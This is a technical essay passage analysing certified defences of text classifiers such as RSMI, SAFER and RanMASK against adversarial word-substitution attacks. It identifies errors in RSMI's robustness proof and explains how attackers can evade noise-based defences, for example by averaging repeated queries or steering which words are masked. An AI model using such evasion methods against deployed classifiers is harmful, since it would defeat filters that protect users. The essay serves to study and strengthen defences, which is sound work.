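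Attack programs usually replace the words that matter most to the prediction, so the most salient words are also the most likely to have been altered. Masking them forces the network to rely on the context. There is some evidence that gradients can identify altered words. GradMask, an earlier detector by Moon, Joty and Chi, also masks tokens according to their gradients. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025), GradMask detected TextFooler's changes to AG News articles with 96.2% accuracy when the classifier was BERT, but only 80.0% when it was a convolutional network.

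Training uses the same noise and masks, but computes the gradients with the true class. It also adds the gradients to the embeddings, so the network learns from inputs shifted in a direction that raises the loss. For RoBERTa on IMDb reviews, Moon and colleagues used three noise layers with σ = 0.4 and masked four tokens out of at most 256, whereas RanMASK masks most of the text.

In step 4, RSMI accepts the first vote if the p-value of a one-sided binomial test is above 0.98, which is odd because a clear majority normally gives a small p-value. For five votes, the usual p-value is 0.03 if they are unanimous and 0.19 if they split four to one. With two classes, the p-value never exceeds 0.5, so RSMI would always go on to the second vote. The rule makes sense if the test uses the opposite tail, which is the probability that a fair coin gives at most as many votes as the winner received. That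 probability is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.97 for four to one, so only a unanimous vote would pass. But even unanimity among five votes is weak evidence, because five tosses of a fair coin all agree one time in 16.

### The claimed radius and its proof

For the theorem, Moon and colleagues divide the network into L parts, each with its own noise level. They state that the prediction cannot change if the embeddings move by at most

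R = (1/(2σ₁)) · (1 + σ₂²)(1 + σ₃²)…(1 + σ_L²) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are again the probabilities of the two likeliest classes. According to this formula, every additional noise layer increases the radius.

The proof bounds how quickly the class probabilities can change, using six lemmas about Lipschitz constants:

- **Lemma 1:** If a function has values between 0 and 1, its average over Gaussian noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ.
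- **Lemma 2:** Φ⁻¹ of such an average has a Lipschitz constant of σ.
- **Lemma 3:** Averaging a normalised layer over noise divides its constant by 1 + σ².
- **Lemma 4:** When one function feeds into another, the product of their constants is a valid constant for the combination.
- **Lemma 5:** For two noisy parts, Φ⁻¹ of the class probability therefore has a constant of σ₁/(1 + σ₂²).
- **Lemma 6:** If this constant is K for every class, the prediction is safe within a radius of (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(2K).

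Applying Lemma 3 once for each further layer gives the theorem. Lemmas 1, 4 and 6 are correct, but the other three are not.

### A radius that grows as the noise vanishes

With one noise layer, the product in the theorem disappears and the radius is

(1/(2σ)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This contradicts equation (2) of the same paper, the formula of Cohen and colleagues, which has σ/2 where the theorem has 1/(2σ). The two agree only if σ = 1. For a 90% to 10% vote with σ = 0.4, equation (2) gives a radius of 0.51 and the theorem gives 3.20. Two more noise layers at the same level would raise the theorem's radius to 4.31.

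The error is in Lemma 2. Its proof is sound for σ = 1, where the constant is 1, and the slip comes in extending it to other noise levels. Let h be a function with values between 0 and 1, let X be standard Gaussian noise, and let H(x) be the average of h(x + σX). The correct extension defines a rescaled function h̃(z) = h(σz), whose average over standard noise is

H̃(z) = E[h̃(z + X)] = E[h(σz + σX)] = H(σz).

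Hence H(x) = H̃(x/σ). Moving x by a distance r moves x/σ by r/σ, so Φ⁻¹(H) changes by at most r/σ. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/σ, and setting K = 1/σ in Lemma 6 gives the factor σ/2 from equation (2).

Moon and colleagues define h̃(z) = h(z/σ) instead, which leads to

H̃(σx) = E[h(x + X/σ)].

This is the average over noise with standard deviation 1/σ, not σ. They adapted the lemma from Jerry Li's lecture notes, *Lecture 14* (2019), which contain the same error. But the notes state the final theorem with the correct factor of σ/2. So does *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), whose proof the notes follow.

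The unprotected classifier from the opening section is a counterexample to the theorem. It rates the review positive with 99% confidence, but negative if "spotless" replaces "perfect". Adding a tiny amount of noise to the embeddings hardly changes either result. With p_A = 0.99, the theorem gives a radius of about 2.33/σ, which is 233 for σ = 0.01 and 2,330 for σ = 0.001. A small enough σ therefore makes the radius larger than the distance between the two words' embeddings, and the theorem then guarantees that the prediction stays positive when it actually turns negative.

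The formula also doesn't match the experiments. With three noise layers and two masked tokens, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the attack success rate from 35.3% to 24.2%, but for the same vote, the theorem gives a 38% smaller radius at σ = 0.4.

### Why further noise layers do not enlarge the radius

Correcting Lemma 2 would still leave the factors of 1 + σ², which come from Lemma 3. Normalisation gives a layer's outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the proof, Moon and colleagues treat the layer itself as the bell-shaped normal density. In one dimension, that curve has a maximum slope of 0.242. Averaging it over Gaussian noise widens it and does reduce its maximum slope by a factor of 1 + σ².

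But a layer with normally distributed outputs is not the same function as the normal density. If x has a standard normal distribution, the function h(x) = x has standard normal outputs, and its slope is 1 everywhere. Averaging over noise does not change it. The same is true of any linear layer:

E[W(x + δ) + b] = Wx + W·E[δ] + b = Wx + b,

because the noise δ has mean zero. If W triples its input, the Lipschitz constant is 3 before and after averaging. Lemma 3 would lower it to 2.59 for σ = 0.4. Averaging can make a function with sharp bends smoother, and it never increases the Lipschitz constant, but no general rule says that it lowers the constant by a fixed factor.

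Lemma 5 also requires a finite Lipschitz constant for each part of the network. Moon and colleagues justify one of these constants by saying they clip gradients during training. Clipping limits how much the weights can change in one training step, but it doesn't limit how much the output changes when the input changes, which is what a Lipschitz constant bounds. Suppose a layer computes wx and clipping keeps each change in w to at most 0.1. After 1,000 steps, w could still have grown by 100, and the layer would then multiply any change in its input by about 100.

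The proof of Lemma 5 then sets the product of three Lipschitz constants, for Φ⁻¹ and the two parts, equal to σ₁ and divides one of these constants by 1 + σ₂². This doesn't follow from Lemma 4, because the product is only an upper bound on the true constant. If the true constant is 2 and the product is 10, halving one factor lowers the product to 5 but may leave the true constant at 2. Φ⁻¹ also has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its slope is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 38 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

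Even with correct constants, the proof would apply to a different classifier. It assumes that the network averages each layer's output over the noise and passes that average to the next layer, whereas RSMI runs the whole network with noise and averages only the final results. Suppose the first layer outputs 1 for a positive input and −1 for a negative one, and the second layer outputs "positive" if its input is at least 0.5 away from zero. The original input is 0, and noise with σ = 0.4 is added to the input of each layer. The first layer's average output is then 0, so the network assumed in the proof outputs "positive" about 21% of the time, while RSMI passes on 1 or −1 and outputs "positive" about 89% of the time.

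The first layer returns 1 and −1 equally often, so its average output is 0. The second layer outputs "positive" 21% of the time when it receives this average and 89% of the time when it receives the actual outputs, as in RSMI, so the two procedures predict opposite classes for the same input.

### Masks that depend on the text

The theorem does not cover masking. Moon and colleagues give a separate, informal argument for it. They treat the largest gradient at the given text as a Lipschitz constant and reason that masking the tokens with the largest gradients must lower it. But a gradient at one point does not limit the slope at other points. Masking one token can also increase the gradients of the others, since the network's output then depends on them.

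A bigger problem is that an attacker can influence which words RSMI masks. Suppose the attacker replaces "perfect" with a word whose embedding is 0.4 away, which is within a radius of 0.51. If the new word has a smaller gradient, "performance" may become the most salient word. RSMI then masks "performance" instead of the word in the attacked position, so the masked versions of the original and attacked texts differ in two positions. If the mask's embedding is 1.4 away from those of both "performance" and the attacker's word, masking increases the distance between the texts from 0.4 to √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.

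RanMASK chooses masks without looking at the words, and its counting argument depends on this, so the argument does not apply to gradient-guided masks. Smoothing methods that choose the noise level from the input have a similar problem. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier certificates for such methods were unjustified.

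### What can still be certified

Moon and colleagues posted their preprint in May 2023, and the conference version followed in July. There seems to be no correction of the theorem, but the standard Gaussian certificate applies to a modified version of RSMI:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a fixed σ to all the token embeddings.
2. Compute the gradients from these noisy embeddings alone, and choose the masks accordingly.
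3. Mask the chosen positions in the same noisy embeddings and classify the result.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with new noise for every vote.

Steps 2 and 3 together form one base classifier whose only input is the noisy text. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows any base classifier, so the mask may depend on that input. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) derives the same rule from differential privacy, where further processing of a noisy value cannot weaken its guarantee. The radius is therefore the usual Gaussian one, with p_A and p_B now describing the votes of the complete procedure. Extra noise in later layers is allowed, but it does not add to the radius and may reduce it by making the vote less decisive.

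Adding noise to the embeddings is feasible for large models too. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) uses such noise to defend models that generate text.

The published RSMI does not meet these conditions. An analysis of its hidden layers attributes the noise reduction to noise at layers 1, 5 and 9. If the first noise enters at the output of layer 1, the Gaussian radius limits changes to that output, not to the embeddings. Converting it to a radius for the embeddings requires dividing by a Lipschitz constant for the computation between the embeddings and the noise. If that constant were 10, a radius of 0.51 would shrink to 0.05. For an ordinary Transformer layer the constant may be much larger, since dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant and layer normalisation can be very steep.

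Lécuyer and colleagues explain this requirement in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), and add that no connection may bypass the noise and carry the clean values to a later layer. Each half of a Transformer block creates such a bypass by adding its result to its own input, so the noise has to come after that addition. RSMI's masks bypass the noise too, because the gradients with respect to the embeddings also depend on the clean input to the first layer.

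One could also choose the mask from one noisy copy of the embeddings and classify another, but two noisy copies reveal more about the original text than one. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the certificate is the same as for a single noise level σ with

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

With σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.4, the combined σ is 0.28, so a 90% to 10% vote certifies a radius of 0.36 instead of 0.51. To certify 0.51 with the same vote, each copy would need a σ of about 0.57.

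Lyu and colleagues applied this to images, using the first noisy copy to mask unimportant pixels. The method raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and face photographs by 1 to 15 percentage points, and certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the analysis to image denoising in many steps. In the two-step method, an attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount, so masking pixels reduces the total possible change and allows less noise in the second copy. Masking has neither benefit with an ℓ2 ball, because an attacker can put the whole change into the positions that remain visible. For word embeddings, masks could therefore increase the radius only by making the vote more decisive.

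A certificate would also require more than five votes. At a failure probability of 0.001, five unanimous votes only show that the winner's true share is at least 0.25, and it must exceed one half. RSMI also uses the same mask for all five runs, so they are not independent samples of the whole procedure. Fifty unanimous votes with σ = 0.4 could certify a radius of 0.45, provided each came from a fresh run of the modified procedure.

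That radius would still be a distance between embeddings, and replacing one word may move the embedding further than that. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no theoretical guarantee that a perturbed sample will always lie within the ball", and therefore describe their study as limited to an empirical validation of RSMI.

### Accuracy under attack

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Moon and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. The third, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences, and the classifier decides whether the sentence answers the question. The table shows RoBERTa-base's accuracy under the TextFooler attack. The model in the second row was also trained on texts that an attack program had altered.

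| Method | IMDb | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5% | 23.9% | 19.8% |
| Training on attacked texts | 28.9% | 61.0% | – |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 49.3% | 33.8% |
| RSMI, no masks at inference | 47.0% | 66.4% | 34.1% |
| RSMI | 73.4% | 74.1% | 49.0% |

These accuracies were measured under specific attacks, so a different attack could lower them. On unaltered texts, RSMI's accuracy was 93.0% on IMDb, 94.3% on AG News and 91.8% on QNLI, within half a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. On IMDb, its accuracy was 76.2% under PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, and 83.0% under BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacements. The figure of 73.4% comes from the best of three training runs, which averaged 71.0%.

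The larger versions of RoBERTa and BERT did better still. Under TextFooler on IMDb, RoBERTa-Large with RSMI reached 87.4% accuracy, 66.2 points more than with ordinary fine-tuning, and BERT-Large reached 79.3%. T5-Large, the largest model tested, reached only 62.9%.

For these attacks, Moon and colleagues averaged the class scores in the second stage, because a vote would have hidden small changes from TextFooler. With voting, RSMI's accuracy on IMDb rose from 73.4% to 81.9%, so averaging is the more demanding test. But raw class scores are not probabilities, and averaging them can select a different class than voting would, so even a correct version of the theorem would not apply directly to the classifier they attacked.

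### How much of the gain comes from confusing the attacker

TextFooler and similar programs first estimate how important each word is by removing it and measuring how much the score of the correct class drops. If the classifier adds new noise on every run, these estimates are partly random, and the program may target unimportant words. The classifier can then do well in a test even though the program missed changes that would fool it.

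*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvFooler, a defence that relies on this effect alone. AdvFooler adds noise to the hidden layers of a trained model, without retraining, masks or voting. On IMDb, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.4% to 63.7%, but it provides no certificate.

An attacker can remove much of the noise by repeating each query and averaging the scores. Hoang and colleagues tried this against AdvFooler with BERT on AG News:

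| Defence and attack | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|
| No defence | 36.8% |
| AdvFooler, ordinary attack | 50.1% |
| AdvFooler, averaging attack with the same number of queries | 70.2% |
| AdvFooler, averaging attack with ten times as many queries | 41.0% |

Averaging weakens the attack under the original query limit because the queries run out. With ten times as many queries, averaging reduces AdvFooler's advantage over the undefended model from 13.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether such an attack is practical depends on how many queries the system allows.

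The published attacks on RSMI did not average in this way. RSMI should be less vulnerable to averaging, because it already averages 50 copies whenever it reaches the second stage, so its scores contain less noise. Unlike AdvFooler, it is also trained on noisy and masked texts. But some of its success probably has the same cause. Moon and colleagues took altered texts that had fooled RSMI and classified them 1,000 more times with new noise and masks, and most were classified correctly. Many of the attacks had therefore succeeded only because of a favourable random draw, and an attacker who can submit the same message repeatedly may eventually get another favourable draw.

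Moon and colleagues found a clear case of this effect when they tested masks without noise layers or the two-stage vote. They compared gradient-guided masks with random ones and measured how often attacks succeeded:

| Masked tokens | Random masks, 1 copy | Random masks, 50 copies | Gradient-guided masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 96.3% | 83.1% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
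| 4 | 65.3% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 96.3% | 80.7% |

Attacks succeed least often against a single random mask and much more often when the classifier averages over 50, so Moon and colleagues conclude that random masks protect mostly by disrupting the attack program. The gradient-guided masks in this test are not random, so they can't protect in that way, yet they did better than 50 random masks for every number of masked tokens. But the difference was only one or two points for three or four tokens, and at least 80% of attacks still succeeded. With noise and the two-stage vote, only 21% of attacks succeeded against RoBERTa on IMDb, so masks alone do not explain RSMI's results.

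Hoang and colleagues also tested RSMI. On IMDb, its accuracy under TextFooler was 51.4%, compared with 49.1% for AdvFooler on BERT. Moon and colleagues had reported 56.4% for RSMI with BERT, although their attacks could change more words. Differences in training might explain why Hoang and colleagues' result was lower. On AG News under BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to find replacement words, RSMI had a larger lead, 63.3% to 53.4%.

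The extra protection makes RSMI slower. On QNLI, it took 3.5 times as long per prediction as an ordinary model and 1.9 times as long to train. Without masks at inference there was no slowdown, but accuracy under attack was lower. In tests by Hoang and colleagues, RSMI took 1,015 seconds to classify the IMDb test set, while AdvFooler took 87 seconds.

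## What a certificate leaves out: meaning, unlisted edits and the running system

A certificate's perturbation set may leave out changes that people make to texts, and it may include texts that should get a different prediction. The proof is also about a mathematical description of the classifier, whereas the running program makes rounding errors and receives texts from new sources.

### Boxes that contain few sentences

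A region of the embedding space can contain infinitely many vectors but hardly any that correspond to text. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this the embedding gap and measures it on two sets of questions to chatbots. The classifier has to recognise people asking whether they are talking to a machine in the first set, and medical questions in the second. A Transformer called Sentence-BERT turns each question into a vector, and the proofs cover only the small two-layer network, with 30 inputs, that classifies the vector.

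Casadio and colleagues drew a region around each question of the relevant class and ran ERAN, a verifier based on linear bounds. They then counted how many automatically reworded questions had vectors inside any of the regions, including regions that ERAN had not verified. In a cube of size ε, each coordinate can move by at most ε.

| Region around each question | Robot: regions verified | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: regions verified | Medical: rewordings inside |
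|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around sample rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small cubes contain just 10 of the 11,209 reworded medical questions, but someone comparing only the share of verified regions would still choose them.

The last row uses what Casadio and colleagues call semantic subspaces. They reword each question several times, embed the results, rotate the space for a tighter fit and enclose the vectors in a box. For the robot questions, these boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes but contain more rewordings. Together the boxes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the space that the training questions span, so volume is a poor guide to how much text a region contains. Using a complete verifier and training on the worst points that a gradient search found in the boxes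 raised the verified share to 45% for robot questions and 82% for medical ones.

A second experiment counted only rewordings inside verified boxes, and 21.7% of the robot questions and 70.6% of the medical ones qualified. These rewordings appear to be the same ones that define the boxes. If so, a verified box contains its own rewordings by construction, which would explain why the figures are so close to the shares of boxes verified, 21.9% and 73.5%. It is unclear how many rewordings by real users would fall inside a verified box.

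A region can also contain sentences from the wrong class. Up to 3 of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions contained a reworded question from the other class. One was "You a chump" (reworded from "Are you a chump?"), which the network provably classifies as a robot question. None of the 989 medical boxes had this problem.

There is less evidence about how much text a ball contains when the certificate covers a Transformer's own layers. Shi and colleagues compared their certified radii with the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction, but that distance doesn't show how many harmless replacements lie closer.

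### Do listed synonyms keep the meaning?

Synonym lists avoid the embedding gap because every member of the perturbation set is a real text. Whether these texts keep the original meaning depends on the method used to build the lists. Attack programs get substitutes from WordNet, from the nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart, or from BERT's predictions, with the original word either masked or visible.

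Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined all four methods on AG News articles. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but the attack program PWWS ignores the sense, so it may replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" with "urge" as well as "commend". Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced, 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% received one in a different sense. Nearest neighbours did worse, with an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in another among the 30 nearest to a replaced word. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer synonyms and occasionally an antonym.

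This test is strict because a program guesses the sense of each word and WordNet omits some acceptable replacements. Jia and colleagues used shorter, filtered lists for their certificates, so a larger share of those substitutes should be acceptable.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed crowd workers single replacements in context and asked whether they preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 7, TextFooler's replacements averaged 3.47 and those of PWWS 2.70. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 13% of those from PWWS scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). Most attacks change several words, and if each replacement is valid with probability q, independently of the others, an attack with i replacements is valid with probability qⁱ. For TextFooler, that is 24% for one replacement, 6% for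 two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four programs did not preserve the meaning.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when they asked ChatGPT whether successful attacks were similar in meaning to the originals. It accepted 73% of them. Part of the difference probably comes from the wording of the question. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that raters may call two sentences similar because they differ in only a few words, and recommends asking whether the changes preserve the meaning. ChatGPT's answers fit this explanation, since it accepted 58% of TextFooler's attacks on short AG News articles and 85% of those on longer IMDB reviews.

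For a certificate, a synonym swap needs to preserve only the correct label, which is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after such a swap. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of the "vulnerable" ones, where the swap changed the model's prediction. In the other 29%, the model's new prediction may have been correct.

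A certificate for synonym lists covers every combination of swaps, so small shifts in meaning can add up. If each swap kept the sentiment 85% of the time, independently of the others, all five swaps in a text would keep it only 44% of the time. The true figure depends on the words, and some odd combinations are harmless. One attack by Jia and colleagues turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky", which is still negative. But when a permitted combination does change the correct label, a certificate guarantees that the classifier's prediction stays the same. Certified training also encourages this, which may explain part of the accuracy it loses on unaltered texts.

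### Attackers with another list

In the lists of Jia and colleagues, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no neighbours, so the certificate does not cover any change to them. The lists also apply only to the original text. If an attacker replaces a word with a neighbour, then replaces that neighbour with one of its own neighbours, the resulting text may be outside the perturbation set.

*Double Perturbation* reports that the attack BAE was more effective than other attacks against robustly trained models because it can use words outside the synonym lists. The training had protected the models mainly against substitutions from those lists.

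Other kinds of edit cause similar problems. Zhang and colleagues collected altered texts that had fooled an unprotected classifier and gave them to *SAFER*, whose certificate covers only listed synonyms. Averaged over datasets and models, *SAFER* correctly classified 86.5% of TextFooler's texts, 71.8% of texts with inserted synonyms and 66.8% of texts with deleted words. It therefore helped against edits that its certificate doesn't cover, but its certified accuracy for those edits is zero. An attack optimised against *SAFER* itself, rather than against an unprotected classifier, could also do more damage.

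### When a stable prediction has to be wrong

Certificates based on Hamming or edit distance need no list of allowed edits, but they also cover changes that reverse the meaning. If a classifier correctly rates "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with a certified radius of one word, it must wrongly rate "Terrible performance by the actor" positive too. Certified accuracy counts the first review as a success and includes the error on the second only if that review is also in the test set.

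The conflict limits what any method can achieve. Let two texts with different correct labels be D substitutions apart, and suppose a classifier gets both right, with certified radii r and r′. Then

r + r′ ≤ D − 1.

If a classifier gives different labels to two texts that differ in D words, their certified radii can add up to at most D − 1. Suppose the sum were larger, and let r be the first text's radius. Changing up to r of the differing words in the first text to match the second would then produce a text within both radii, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. Both radii must therefore be zero when D = 1, while radii of two and three are possible when D = 6. The same argument works for edit distance.

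On short sentiment texts, a prediction may fail to certify because the classifier correctly responds to words that change the label. RanMASK's median certified radius on SST-2 is two words, and changing two words is enough to reverse many one-sentence reviews, so a certificate can guarantee the same prediction for texts whose correct labels differ. A better proof or a larger model cannot remove this limit, because the correct labels themselves change.

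One defence of these certificates is that many attackers do not want to change the correct label. A spammer, for example, wants the message to get past the filter and remain spam. A certificate for all texts within six edits of that message covers every disguise within six edits that leaves it spam. The certificate also covers texts that are no longer spam, but this does no harm as long as hardly anybody sends a legitimate message that close to a spam message.

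This defence works well when many parts of a text point to the same label. Changing six words rarely turns a 200-word advertisement into a private letter, or an article about football into one about banking. The defence fails when a single detail determines the label. A phishing e-mail may copy a bank's genuine message and change only the web address. A filter that classifies both messages correctly must then have a radius of zero on each, because they are one substitution apart and a larger radius on either would guarantee an error on the other. Before relying on a radius, a company could search its own messages for pairs with different labels that lie within that radius of each other.

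### From a test set to incoming messages

Certified accuracy is a share of test texts, so it depends on where those texts came from. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of 1,000 IMDB reviews. The sampling error of that figure is about 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, but only for reviews from the same source. Suppose a classifier has certificates for 80% of long reviews and 30% of short ones. On a test set with 90% long reviews, its certified accuracy is 75%. If half of the reviews it later receives are short, the figure drops to 55%, although every certificate is still valid.

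Accuracy can also fall when the wording of inputs changes. Casadio and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network recognised 91.3% of robot questions in the test set but only 71.9% after automatic rewording. Certified accuracy includes only correct predictions, so it could not have exceeded 71.9% on the reworded questions, however good the verifier. A network trained on the boxes recognised 98.6% of the original questions and 94.7% of the reworded ones, but it also labelled more unrelated questions as robot questions.

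An incoming message has no label to check against, so a certified prediction may still be wrong. The recipient also doesn't know whether somebody has altered the message. This matters little with Hamming and edit distance, which are the same in both directions. If the received message has a certified radius of three and the attacker made at most three edits, the original would have got the same prediction. Nearest-neighbour lists lack this symmetry. One word can be among another's eight nearest neighbours without the reverse being true, so a certificate for the received text may not cover the original.

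Processing before the classifier can also change the distance between the original and edited text. Suppose a filter keeps only the first 200 words of a message and then applies random deletion. Inserting one word at the start also pushes out the 200th word, so one edit to the message becomes two edits to the shortened text. A radius of three then covers only one insertion of this kind. If the filter shortens the text after the random deletion, the shortening is part of the base classifier and the full radius applies.

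Rounding the weights to eight bits to save memory also invalidates the certificates, because it creates a different network.

### Rounding errors in the proof

Most certificates are theorems about real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. If a verifier reports a lower bound of 0.000001 on the margin but its rounding errors are larger than that, it may not have proved that the margin is positive.

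Interval arithmetic can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting bounds are sound for the network in exact arithmetic. But the network that users run also rounds, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The certified margin therefore has to exceed the largest rounding error that the running network can make.

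Certificates that use an optimisation program have an additional problem, because the solver stops close to the optimum rather than exactly at it. Ataei's conic certificate needs an upper bound on the output of an attention head, and the value the solver returns may be too low.

Ataei guards against this with a safe dual bound, which is valid even if the solver hasn't found the optimum. For example, suppose we want an upper limit on x, given that 3x ≤ 1 and that x lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the first constraint by any λ ≥ 0 gives 3λx ≤ λ. With λ = 1/3 this becomes x ≤ 1/3, the exact answer. A solver might return λ = 0.333 and report 0.333 as the limit, which is slightly too low. However, multiplying by this λ proves that 0.999x ≤ 0.333. Since x is at most 1, the remaining 0.001x is at most 0.001, so x ≤ 0.334. This limit is valid but slightly loose, and a worse λ would only make it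 looser. Ataei also adds an allowance for rounding errors in this last calculation.

Randomised smoothing is less affected by errors inside the network, since its theorem allows any base classifier. With Gaussian noise, however, the proof assumes that adding noise to the original text and to the changed text can produce the same vectors. A computer generates only finitely many noise values, so the two sets of noisy vectors might not overlap exactly, and a contrived classifier could tell them apart by their last digits. Random masks don't have this problem because the set of possible masks is finite even in the proof.

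### Faults in the verifier

A verifier can also contain mistakes. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, note that experts prove the soundness of each new bound-propagation method by hand, which is slow and requires considerable experience. Their procedure, ProveSound, automates these proofs. The developer writes the rules for each operation in ConstraintFlow, a small specialised language, and ProveSound uses a solver for logical formulas to check whether any input to the operation could break them.

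The upper line for ReLU on a range [l, u] that contains zero is u(z − l)/(u − l). Suppose a developer omits the −l in the numerator, writing uz/(u − l). The solver searches for values of l, u and z for which ReLU(z) exceeds this line, and soon finds l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where ReLU gives 1 and the faulty line gives 0.5. No such values exist for the correct line, so the rule is sound for every possible range.

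A verifier has to work for networks of any shape, so checking one network in this way would not be enough. ProveSound therefore uses symbols instead of particular weights and connections to represent the relevant part of an arbitrary network. If every rule is sound, any sequence of rules is also sound, and the result holds for networks with any number of layers. Singh and colleagues include the multiplication of two varying values among the operations they consider, which attention requires.

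ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the software that applies them. Singh and colleagues explain that the usual libraries, such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN, are too large and complicated for this kind of proof. A programmer can still implement a correct rule incorrectly in such a library, and rounding errors remain. ProveSound also covers only bound propagation, so it would not have caught the false theorem behind RSMI or the unsound correction in RanMASK.

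Attacking the certified texts is a simple test for every kind of certificate. If an attack inside the certified set changes a prediction, a deterministic verifier has a fault. With a probabilistic verifier, an occasional attack may succeed by chance, but repeated successes above the stated error rate also suggest a fault. If every attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the verifier is sound, because loose bounds can hide a mistake. For example, if a text's true margin is 0.8 and the verifier reports a lower bound of 0.3 when it should report −0.4, no attack on that text will reveal the error.
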